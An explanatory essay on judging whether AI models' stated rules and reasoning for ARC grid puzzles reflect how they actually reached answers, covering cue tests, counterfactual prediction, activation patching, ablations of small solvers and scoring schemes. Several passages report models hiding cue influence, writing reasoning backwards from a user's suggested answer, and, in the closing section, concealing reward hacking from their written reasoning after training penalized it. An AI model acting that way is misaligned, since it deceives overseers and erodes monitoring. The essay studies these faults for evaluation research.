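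METR also had o3 read the traces without telling it which runs included a cue. It identified 99.3% of the runs with a cue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reports that 11 models often followed simple cues without mentioning them but hardly ever did so when the cue required computation.

The evidence is mixed on whether models need a reasoning trace to solve ARC puzzles. Models without extended reasoning did far worse than reasoning models on ConceptARC puzzles given as text, even though Beger and colleagues had asked them to include some reasoning in their answers. But these were different models, so extended reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In PotARCin, Claude with its reasoning turned off still passed all five tasks on more than half as many puzzles as it did with low reasoning effort. Some small networks produce grids without writing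 any words.

Whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer probably depends on the puzzle. A strong model may be able to identify the largest shape without written reasoning, so its trace need not reflect how it did so. It is much less likely to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle with several interacting rules without that reasoning. An evaluator could adapt METR's method by first testing the model on each puzzle with reasoning turned off, then giving more weight to the traces for the puzzles it failed.

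This defence covers traces but not the rules stated in answers. If a model needed to compare colour numbers in writing, the comparison should appear in its trace, but its answer could still say "keep the largest shape".

### Predicting new answers from the explanation

A faithful rule should help a reader predict what the model will do next. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too, and the explanation has misled the reader if the model answers that they don't.

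Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Other models then had to predict its decision about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

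$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations improved predictions for every model, but most of the errors remained.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

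An explanation might help just because it is sensible, without reflecting anything specific to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This seems right, but the other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

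Explanations may be less useful for predicting stranger behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models didn't improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

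Grid puzzles suit this kind of test because a precise rule determines every cell of the next output, whereas a reader can't use an explanation of one news summary to predict the words of the next. Medical profiles are more like grid puzzles than open-ended prompts are, which is mildly encouraging, but an unintended rule is also a kind of unusual behaviour.

### Swapping the colour codes

The largest-shape puzzle could illustrate this test, although no one has reported running the experiment. In the test input, the large orange block (7) has both the greatest size and the highest number. Swapping the codes 4 and 7 throughout the puzzle separates the rule based on size from the rule based on number. The demonstrations stay the same because neither contains a 4 or a 7.

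```
Original test input       After the swap

4 0 0 0 0 0               7 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 7 7 7               0 0 0 4 4 4
0 0 0 7 7 7               0 0 0 4 4 4
0 0 0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0 0               1 1 0 0 0 0

Predicted output:         Predicted output:
largest shape             highest colour number

0 0 0 0 0 0               7 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 4 4 4               0 0 0 0 0 0
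0 0 0 4 4 4               0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0 0 0
```

If the model solves the puzzle by size, it should keep the same block as before, now written with 4s. If it uses colour numbers, it should keep the single cell. The evaluator compares the new answer with the rule the model stated for the original puzzle:

| Stated rule | Shape kept after the swap | Likely explanation |
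|---|---|---|
| Highest colour number | Single cell | The stated rule was at work |
| Highest colour number | Large block | The model used another rule, at least this time |
| Largest shape | Large block | The model used size or something closely related |
| Largest shape | Single cell | The model used colour numbers without reporting it |

The model must not see its earlier rule when it gets the new puzzle. If it did, it could apply the rule correctly even if it had made the rule up.

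One run isn't enough, because a model may find a different rule each time, as the models in the ConceptARC study often did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that the outcome of a single run can't settle whether explanations are faithful. Suppose the model attempts the original puzzle 20 times and states the colour-number rule in 12 runs and the size rule in eight. If its rules are faithful, it should keep the single cell in about 12 of 20 runs after the swap. If it keeps the large block every time, the colour-number rule probably didn't produce its answers, and the same goes for the size rule if it keeps the single cell every time.

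The evaluator also needs a control, since any change to the digits might cause errors. Swapping 4 and 5 would turn the single cell into a 5 and leave the orange block with both the greatest size and the highest number. Both rules would then predict the original answer, so any change in the model's choice would be noise. Beger and colleagues instead replaced all the digits with symbols when they tested GPT-5.2. That test is less informative because it removes the order of the numbers, and they recorded only whether accuracy fell.

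The swap can't distinguish between rules that still give the same answer afterwards. If the largest shape is still the widest, for example, a model that keeps the widest shape would look like one that keeps the largest. A model that had considered both rules might also choose between them differently once they gave different answers. But across many puzzles and swaps, the test would show how well a stated rule predicts what the model will do, which can't be established from a plausible rule or a matching grid.

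### How well people report their reasons

People don't always know their reasons either. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one they thought was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by naming causes that seem plausible, and that outsiders who hear about the situation tend to name the same ones.

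The human rules in the ConceptARC study are also stated rules, and nobody tested whether they reflect how people reached their answers. Someone might recognize the right shape at a glance and then write down a rule that played no part in the choice. Comparing o3's 27% with people's 7% is still fair if the comparison is limited to stated rules. But if people are better than models at giving the explanation a reader expects, part of the difference may come from how they describe their reasoning.

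The colour-code swap wouldn't help with people, who see colours rather than numbers, but a similar test could use a feature they can see. For instance, if the largest shape was always on the left in the demonstrations, an experimenter could move it to the right in the test input and check whether people who had written "keep the largest shape" still chose it.

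## Evidence from inside the model

The colour-code swap changes the puzzle. Researchers with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can instead keep the puzzle the same and change what happens inside the model. If a model keeps the largest shape because of its size, some part of the model should represent size, and altering that part should change which shape the model keeps.

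### Probing and patching

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into activations, which are lists of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the puzzle from these numbers, such as which shape is largest. If the probe succeeds on new puzzles, the activations contain that information.

The network may not use the information that a probe finds, though. Colour numbers are part of the input, so a probe could probably recover the highest one even from a network that chooses shapes by size.

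Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and saves the activations from the second run. She then reruns the first input with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. In the largest-shape puzzle, the second input might have a large yellow block where the first has a single yellow cell. If the patch makes the model keep the single yellow cell, the component probably carries information about size, and the model uses it. If only a patch to the colour numbers changes the answer, the model was not following the rule "keep the largest shape".

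A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another component may carry the same information.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic has asked whether Claude's written reasoning shows the steps it took or is sometimes an argument made up for "a foregone conclusion". In 2025 its researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers and found a clear mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation. The model correctly gave 36 + 59 as 95, but when they asked how it had got that answer, it described the method taught in schools.

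*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how the researchers checked this. They built a "replacement model" by replacing parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret, then traced how those components influenced one another and the answer.

| Claude's explanation | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 |
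| Carry the 1 | No such step found |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a number near 92 |

The model works out the last digit and a rough total in parallel, then combines them. The rough total is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, which is 95. The model doesn't need to carry. Its explanation was roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the rest. Checking whether the explanation was consistent with the answer would not have revealed the error, because the school method also gives 95.

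The component for 6 + 9 was also active when the model processed a list of scientific references. The model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a start in 1959, and it gave 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the 6 + 9 component affects the last digit as its label implies.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learns to add by a separate process. That seems plausible, though the question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous. Even a person who answered at a glance might take it as a request to justify the answer and recite the school method.

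Internal evidence can also support the obvious explanation. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how the same model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found components for Texas that contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with the components for California, the model answered Sacramento. An explanation that mentioned Texas would therefore have included something the model used.

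The researchers examined written reasoning in the same way. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation they found inside it. A harder problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which the model could not compute internally. When a user suggested that the answer was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, apparently by working backwards from the suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written steps led to the new answer. Cue tests are designed to detect this kind of hidden influence, but here the researchers could also see how the cue entered the calculation.

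### Abstract rules in language models

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines a task that, unlike adding numbers, requires working out a rule from examples, though it is much simpler than ARC. The model sees two sequences of three random words or word fragments and has to supply the last item of a third sequence. In some prompts the last item repeats the first, and in others it repeats the second. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B got 95% right.

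The prompts below use ordinary words to show how the main patching experiment works:

```
Prompt 1: repeat the first     Prompt 2: repeat the second

cat  dog  cat                  dog  cat  cat
sun  pen  sun                  pen  sun  sun
key  cup  ?                    cup  key  ?
```

The right answer to both prompts is "key", and the completed examples in both end in "cat" and "sun". Those words repeat the first word of each example in prompt 1 and the second word in prompt 2. The researchers copied the activations at these positions from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If the activations carried only the words, the model should still answer "key". If they carried the words' roles, the model should switch to repeating the second word and answer "cup", which is wrong for both original prompts.

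The researchers measured the effect with the scores the model gives to each possible next word:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{score}_{\text{cup}} - \text{score}_{\text{key}})_{\text{patched}} - (\text{score}_{\text{cup}} - \text{score}_{\text{key}})_{\text{original}}$$

A positive effect means that the patch moved the model towards "cup", though not necessarily far enough to change its answer.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Heads in the early layers mark whether the last word of each example matches the first or the second. Heads in the middle layers use those marks to predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers find the word with that role in the unfinished line. When the researchers disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero.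 When they disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result.

They also trained a probe on the activations of the first two groups to tell the two rules apart. It was over 98% accurate on words it had not seen in training. Here the patching results suggest that the model uses the information the probe detected.

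Of the 13 open models in the study, all but the old GPT-2 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three groups of heads. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of the first group. The same three stages appeared in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies about synonyms and antonyms, although the verbal analogies often relied on different heads.

These results are good evidence that language models can apply a simple rule without relying on associations between particular words. The abstraction is incomplete, since the activations of the first two groups also kept some information about the words. In Yang and colleagues' first version, the patching scores came from only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain why it sometimes failed.

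### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on a similar task and controlled whether a shortcut was available. In some training sets, any word could play either role. In others, some or all of the words had fixed roles, so a model could learn those roles and ignore the rule.

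Accuracy did not distinguish these models, since all of them were nearly perfect on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. To see whether the models used abstract roles, Li and Webb swapped the average activation for one role with that for the other and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. This happened 98% of the time when any word could play either role, and almost never when every word had a fixed role.

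Li and Webb detected some of the shortcuts with a stricter answer test, in which they reversed the roles of the fixed words so that a model relying on them would answer wrongly. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if all their training words had fixed roles, but models with larger vocabularies passed even then. Their success is a little puzzling given the near-zero result from the swap. The two tests may have used models with different vocabularies or amounts of training, or some models may have followed the rule by a mechanism that the swap didn't affect.

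A model's mechanism can also change while its accuracy stays high. Some models with small vocabularies reached 95% accuracy while the swap still had little effect on their answers. The swap began to change their answers only after much more training on the same data. An examiner who looked only at scores would have concluded that these models had already learned the task.

### Keeping track of objects in an image

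A model that sees a puzzle as an image also has to connect each colour to the right shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They showed it four objects arranged two by two and asked for the colour of one shape. Their analysis suggests that the model first finds the object's position, then uses that position to look up the colour.

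To test this, Assouel and colleagues swapped the internal position codes of two objects and left the image unchanged. If the red square and the blue circle exchanged codes, the model should call the square blue. The swap had the predicted effect 93% to 99% of the time in the layers that look up features, and much less often in earlier layers. They also traced some of the model's errors to failures in this mechanism.

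This could help distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Beger and colleagues inferred misperception from what o3 and Gemini wrote and drew. With an open model, a researcher could check whether the model had represented an object's position correctly before it tried to find a rule. But naming the colour of one of four objects is much simpler than locating every cell in a grid.

### What small ARC solvers depend on

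Some ARC solvers produce only a grid, so any explanation of their answers has to come from evidence inside the model. One such solver is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that drew wide attention in June 2025. Its developers reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and attributed it to a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow planning module guides a fast one.

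ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* put that explanation to the test in August 2025. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles, which was impressive for its size. ARC Prize then ran ablations, which means removing or replacing one part of a system at a time and measuring the effect:

| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
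| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Train only on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations, leaving out 560 other puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within about 4 points of the best result |

The slow and fast modules therefore account for little of the score. Repeated revision matters more, mostly during training. A network trained with revision scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when answering in a single pass.

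The third result is the best evidence of where the correct answers come from. HRM learns most of what it needs for a puzzle from that puzzle's own demonstrations, and training on other puzzles helps only modestly. ARC Prize calls this memorizing solutions to specific tasks, which is a bit harsh because the network never sees the test outputs in training and so has to store something that works on a new input.

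HRM stores part of what it learns in training under an identifier for each puzzle. At test time it receives the input grid and this identifier, but no demonstrations. Its smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, works the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell from 40% to zero when the identifiers were replaced with a blank, and also when they were replaced with those of other puzzles.

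*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that in such models the learned label is the only link between the demonstrations and the test input. Removing it is like giving someone the test grid without the demonstrations, so the result isn't evidence of cheating. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label retrieves a program for the puzzle and the rest of the network runs it, but they acknowledge that they haven't looked inside the network to confirm this. Even if they are right, the result doesn't show whether the program follows the intended rule.

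The same study tested how much the network's repeated processing contributes. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and about 40% after the second, with no real gain from further steps. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle helped more, raising accuracy from 29.25% to 40%. At least for this version of the model, the term "recursive" therefore fits the training process better than the way the model reaches an answer.

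### Finding the rule in a task embedding

In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such a label can contain. They used Vision ARC, a network that scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 according to its developers' paper, *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026). Vision ARC represents each puzzle by a task embedding, a list of 512 numbers that specifies which transformation the main network should apply.

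For a new puzzle, Vision ARC normally starts with a random embedding and trains both it and the main network on the demonstrations. Deliège and colleagues found that the embedding often stayed close to its starting point. Fixing it at random values or zeros made little difference to the score, so the main network could learn the puzzle without it.

They therefore froze the main network and trained only the embedding. Any new information about the rule then had to go into the embedding's 512 numbers. To see whether it did, they made puzzles from 15 known rules, each combining up to two simple operations such as moving an object left or enlarging it. A probe trained on one puzzle per rule identified the rules of 150 new puzzles with 100% accuracy. With the normal procedure, its accuracy was 11%, not far above the 7% expected by chance.

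The normal procedure did better, at 39%, when the researchers trained the probe on embeddings produced the same way as the test embeddings. So those embeddings held some information about the rule, though the main network may hardly have used it.

When only the embedding was trained, the network solved 17% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts, compared with 54% under the normal procedure. On that 17%, the network evidently used the embedding, because nothing else had changed. It must also have already been able to perform the necessary operations. Many of the other puzzles it solved under the normal procedure probably required it to learn something new from the demonstrations. Training the embedding first and the main network afterwards gave the best result, 55%.

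The embeddings also reflect some of the concepts that people see in the puzzles. The researchers assigned concepts by hand to 160 ARC puzzles and found the ConceptARC puzzle with the closest embedding to each. In about 36% of cases, the ConceptARC puzzle's concept was one they had assigned to the ARC puzzle. They give the chance rate as about 6%, but they allowed up to three concepts per puzzle, so it could be as high as 19%. The result is still better than chance, though far from reliable.

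A final set of puzzles, each moving a single cell by up to five places horizontally and vertically, tested how far the learned rules extend. There were 121 possible moves. When the network had trained on 33 well-spread moves, adjusting the embedding was enough to solve almost all the others. But the network could not go beyond the range it had trained on. A network that had learned to move a cell one place and three places to the right could not combine those moves to shift it four places.

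A person would see "move it four places" as the same kind of rule as "move it three places". The probe decoded the moves from the embeddings quite well, but the network had not learned to extend the rule to other distances. Internal evidence of this kind is most useful when combined with tests on new inputs, because a rule that is easy to decode may still apply only to a narrow range of cases.

### Obstacles to doing this for ARC

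Outsiders can't inspect the commercial models that have dominated ARC, but tools exist for tracing circuits in open models. Anthropic has released its own tools, and Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations.

The size of the task is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's researchers traced one output token at a time, and even a two-digit sum involved parallel paths. An ARC answer can have 900 cells and follow thousands of words of reasoning. The researchers' method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to some tokens rather than others. Attention heads were crucial in Yang and colleagues' task, and a model presumably also needs them to compare distant cells in a grid.

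The circuits the researchers found were incomplete. In some experiments, they had to push components far beyond their normal activity to change the model's behaviour, which suggests that they had captured only part of the mechanism. They also selected examples where the method worked, and they report many others where it did not give a satisfactory explanation. Failing to find a "carry the one" step is therefore weaker evidence than successfully replacing Texas with California.

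Patching also requires a guess about what to look for. A researcher who expected Claude to compare the depths of overlapping shapes would probably not have searched for a component that measured their density. Claude's stated rule would have given her a reason to search for one, and she could then have used patching to test whether the model used it.

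## Combining accuracy and explanations in one evaluation

Few evaluators can inspect the internals of the models they test, but any evaluator can ask a model for a rule along with its output grid and report the results for both. When ConceptARC puzzles were given as text, o3 solved far more of them than Claude did, but the two models stated the intended rule about equally often. A full comparison of the models therefore needs both results.

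### Six possible outcomes

A grid is right or wrong, and a rule can be intended, unintended or incorrect. Each combination suggests something different about the solver:

| | Correct grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | It found the concept and applied it | It found the concept but misread the input, miscounted or broke the format |
| Unintended rule | Its rule worked here and may fail on other inputs | Its rule fits the demonstrations but fails on the test input |
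| Incorrect rule | It was lucky, worded its rule badly, or reached the grid in a way the rule doesn't describe | It found no rule that works |

These readings are only likely, since a stated rule may not be the one the solver used.

Beger and colleagues report how often each kind of rule came with correct grids and, separately, with wrong ones. Multiplying those shares by the share of correct or wrong grids gives percentages of all 480 puzzles. With text input and Python, for example, o3 got 75.6% of its grids right, and 72.7% of those came with the intended rule:

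$$0.756 \times 0.727 = 0.550$$

So o3 combined a correct grid with the intended rule on 55.0% of the puzzles, or 264 of them. The other figures below are derived in the same way:

| Grid and rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, intended | 55.0% | 43.8% | 44.2% | 54.0% |
| Correct, unintended | 15.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Correct, incorrect rule | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
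| Correct, not classifiable | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 13.7% |
| Wrong, intended | 2.3% | 2.3% | 13.3% | no data |
| Wrong, unintended | 12.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | no data |
| Wrong, incorrect rule | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.3% | no data |
| Wrong, not classifiable | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6.0% | no data |

The two "intended" rows add up to the share of puzzles on which each model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct: 57.3% for o3, 46.0% for Gemini and 57.5% for Claude. Claude matches o3 on this measure because it so often stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. A more lenient format check would accept about 20 more of Claude's grids. Even if all of them came with the intended rule, Claude would have both parts right on only 48.3% of the puzzles, still well below o3.

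The models also fail differently. When o3 drew a wrong grid, it had usually found a rule that fitted the demonstrations but wasn't the intended one. When Gemini drew one, it had usually found no rule that fitted, and Claude had found the intended rule for three in ten of its wrong grids. A developer would presumably want to fix different things in each model, but the accuracy scores don't show these differences.

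People seem to do slightly worse than o3 in the first row, at 0.73 × 0.740 = 54.0%, but only because missing and unclear rules count against them. If we assume the answers with such rules resemble the rest, the figure rises to 0.73 × 0.911, or about 66.5%. That assumption may be generous, but people would overtake o3 if even a tenth of those answers were based on the intended rule.

### Turning the table into a score

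The simplest way to report both results is in separate columns, one for accuracy and one for intended rules. An evaluator who wants a single number can count an answer only if its rule passes too, or take a weighted average. Applied to the same data, these schemes give:

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule | Both | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 55.0% | 66.5% |
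| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 43.8% | 53.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 44.2% | 56.3% |

Gemini leads Claude on accuracy and trails it on rules, and only two puzzles separate them when both parts have to be right. In a weighted average, their order depends on the weight *w* given to accuracy:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - w) \times \text{intended-rule rate}$$

Gemini comes out ahead only if *w* is above about 68%. Which model comes second therefore depends on whether the weight is 60% or 75%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either. An average can also give the same score to solvers with opposite failings. A solver that draws every grid correctly but states no rules gets 50%, as does one that states every rule but never draws a correct grid.

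Counting an answer only if its rule passes avoids this problem. Both of those solvers would get zero, because a solver scores only when it gives a correct answer and a passing rule for the same puzzle. But the evaluator still has to decide which rules pass. Someone persuaded by Millière and Rathkopf's objection to the human standard might accept any rule that fits the demonstrations. The scores would then be 70.8% for o3, 55.6% for Gemini and 49.4% for Claude, which puts the models back in the order they have on accuracy alone.

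Requiring several successes at once also makes the result for each puzzle less stable. PotARCin's score for passing all five tasks is an extreme case. Beger and colleagues ran the tasks twice on the 400 public puzzles. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 puzzles the first time and 188 the second, but on only 146 puzzles both times. Such a score can measure a model's overall performance fairly well without showing much about whether the model understands a given puzzle.

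A combined score can also hide differences between models when few answers are correct. When the ConceptARC puzzles were presented as images, Claude got both the answer and the rule right on 19 puzzles and Gemini on 22, which is no real difference. Their scores on rules alone differ clearly, at 14.4% for Claude and 23.5% for Gemini.

The share of correct answers that come with the intended rule should not be reported on its own. Claude has the highest share, at 80.3%, but a solver that answered one easy puzzle correctly with the intended rule and declined the rest would get 100%.

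The schemes differ most in how they treat systems that can't explain their answers. Vision ARC, the network that scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, produces grids but no explanations. With separate columns for accuracy and explanations, it would have 60.4% and a blank. It would score zero if every answer needed a rule, and 30.2% if the two were weighted equally. The blank is the most accurate of these results, because the lack of an explanation isn't evidence that the network used the wrong rule. Systems that write a program for some puzzles and draw the grid directly for others would lose credit for every puzzle in the second group, however they solved them.

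Separate columns for accuracy and explanations are therefore the best default, with the full table included so that readers can compute other measures. A contest that needs a single winner could require both a correct answer and a correct explanation, as long as the organizers state that the ranking partly reflects solvers' ability to explain.

### What it costs to read the rules

A computer can compare two grids in a fraction of a second. Two people read each rule from the models' 5,760 ConceptARC answers. If each reading took two minutes, the work took 384 hours. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which introduces a set of text games with hidden rules, paid its annotators $20 an hour. At that rate, the ConceptARC labels would have cost about $7,700.

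Grading every rule is feasible for one study but not for a public contest. By the end of 2024, ARC contests had produced about 10,000 scores on 100 hidden puzzles, so graders would have had to read about a million rules.

An evaluator could instead read a random sample. If a share *p* of a model's correct answers come with the intended rule, the 95% margin of error for a sample of *n* is roughly

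$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.73 and 100 rules, the margin is about 9 percentage points. Samples of that size could distinguish o3's 73% from the 91% for people's classifiable rules, but not from Claude's 80%. Sampling can describe a model overall, but it can't determine whether an individual unread answer should count.

### Language models as graders

Beger and colleagues know of no automatic way to sort the ConceptARC rules and leave developing reliable AI judges to future work. Other researchers already use language models to grade explanations. For example, Wüst and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether models' rules for Bongard problems were right.

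In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the model Qwen3.5-27B scored each stated rule 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with the true rule. Two people also scored 99 of these rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. Alpha was 0.84 between the model and one person, 0.79 between the model and the other, and 0.795 between the two people.

*QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge and reasoning about computer architecture, found a similar result for written answers to technical questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts matched the experts' consensus 89.4% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 90.9% of the 925 responses, and a third expert settled the other 84.

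However, a raw agreement rate can make a judge look more accurate than it is. When people answered ConceptARC tasks correctly and gave rules that could be classified, 91.1% of those rules were the intended ones. A judge that accepted every rule without reading it would therefore agree with the researchers 91.1% of the time. *HERO'S JOURNEY* guarded against this by picking 33 rules at each score level and correcting for chance.

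The direction of a judge's errors also matters. Of o3's 363 correct grids, 264 came with the intended rule. A judge that got 33 of the 363 rules wrong would have an agreement rate of 91%. If it wrongly rejected 13 good rules and wrongly accepted 20 bad ones, o3's score for having both parts right would change only from 55.0% to 56.5%. If all 33 errors were acceptances, the score would be 61.9%, and if they were all rejections, it would be 48.1%, a range wider than the gap between o3 and Claude.

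Some evidence suggests that model judges can be lenient. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) compared a model judge with fixed matching rules on questions about diagrams. The two agreed on 86% to 96% of answers for most of the models tested. The fixed rules were sometimes too strict about nearly correct answers, but the judge also accepted some answers that clearly differed from the stored one.

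Model judges may also read other models' writing more charitably than people do. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people and a model judge tried to predict the answer from a question and another model's written reasoning, without seeing the image. The judge's predictions matched the other model's answers 94.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for people. Perhaps the judge just read more carefully, but it may have filled gaps in the reasoning the same way as the model that wrote it.

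Fluent wording is a particular concern when a judge assesses stated rules. "Fill the enclosed regions" sounds like something a puzzle designer would write, even when the model drew its grid using another rule. "Set to 4 each 0 not joined to the border through other 0s" sounds like a shortcut, although it gives the intended output for the green-outline puzzle. A judge that responded to style would accept the first too readily and reject the second. The agreement rates above don't isolate this bias. An evaluator could measure it by taking rules that people have already classified, making their wording smoother or clumsier without changing their content, and counting how many verdicts change. Rules written as programs avoid the problem because a verifier can run them and check their outputs.

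### The extra demand of explaining

Asking for a rule makes the test harder in ways that may be unrelated to abstract reasoning. Psychologists call such a burden a task demand. For example, a young child may know what a word means but fail a test that requires saying it aloud. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

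One of their tests used the digit matrices modelled on Raven's puzzles. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the missing digits. In the less demanding one, the researchers checked whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability among a fixed list of answers. Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap was larger for small models. The gap also narrowed as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained, so its ability was detectable earlier when it chose from a list than when it had to write the answer.

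The second version can also be easier for other reasons. For example, the researchers acknowledge that its short list of options may provide clues. Neither version required the model to explain anything. But stating a rule differs from solving a puzzle at least as much as writing digits differs from ranking them, so a score that requires explanations probably penalizes small models more than large ones. Hu and Frank advise researchers to specify the extra demands of a test. For a joint score, these would include putting a spatial pattern into words.

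People face this demand too. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes experiments where people learned hidden logical rules from examples. In the last quarter of the trials, they answered about 79% correctly even on the harder type of rule. Yet the paper cites an earlier suggestion that people may be unable to report such rules, because they may not represent them in words or any other expressible form. It adds that different prompts or better pay might still get people to state the rules. If the suggestion is right, some of the unclassifiable human answers in ConceptARC came from people who had the right rule but couldn't express it.

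One way to lower the demand is to let the solver pick a rule from a list, which a computer can also mark. Wüst and colleagues tried this with the 100 Bongard problems:

| Model | States the rule | Picks from all 100 rule pairs | Picks from 10 rule pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |

The list of 100 rules didn't help GPT-4o, though it should have if the model had often found the rule but been unable to state it. Wording may have been a small part of o1's difficulty. All three models did far better with ten options, but a short list lets a solver eliminate the wrong rules without thinking of the right one, much like the answer options in RAVEN.

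An evaluator can estimate how much asking for a rule lowers accuracy by running the same puzzles with and without the request. The evaluator could also ask for the rule in a second question, after the model has given its grid, so that the request can't affect the answer. But the model may then make up a rule to fit the grid it has already given.

### When explanations become a training target

The discussion so far assumes that the solver has no particular incentive to write a rule that looks good. Developers create that incentive if they train a model to score well on its explanations.

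Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

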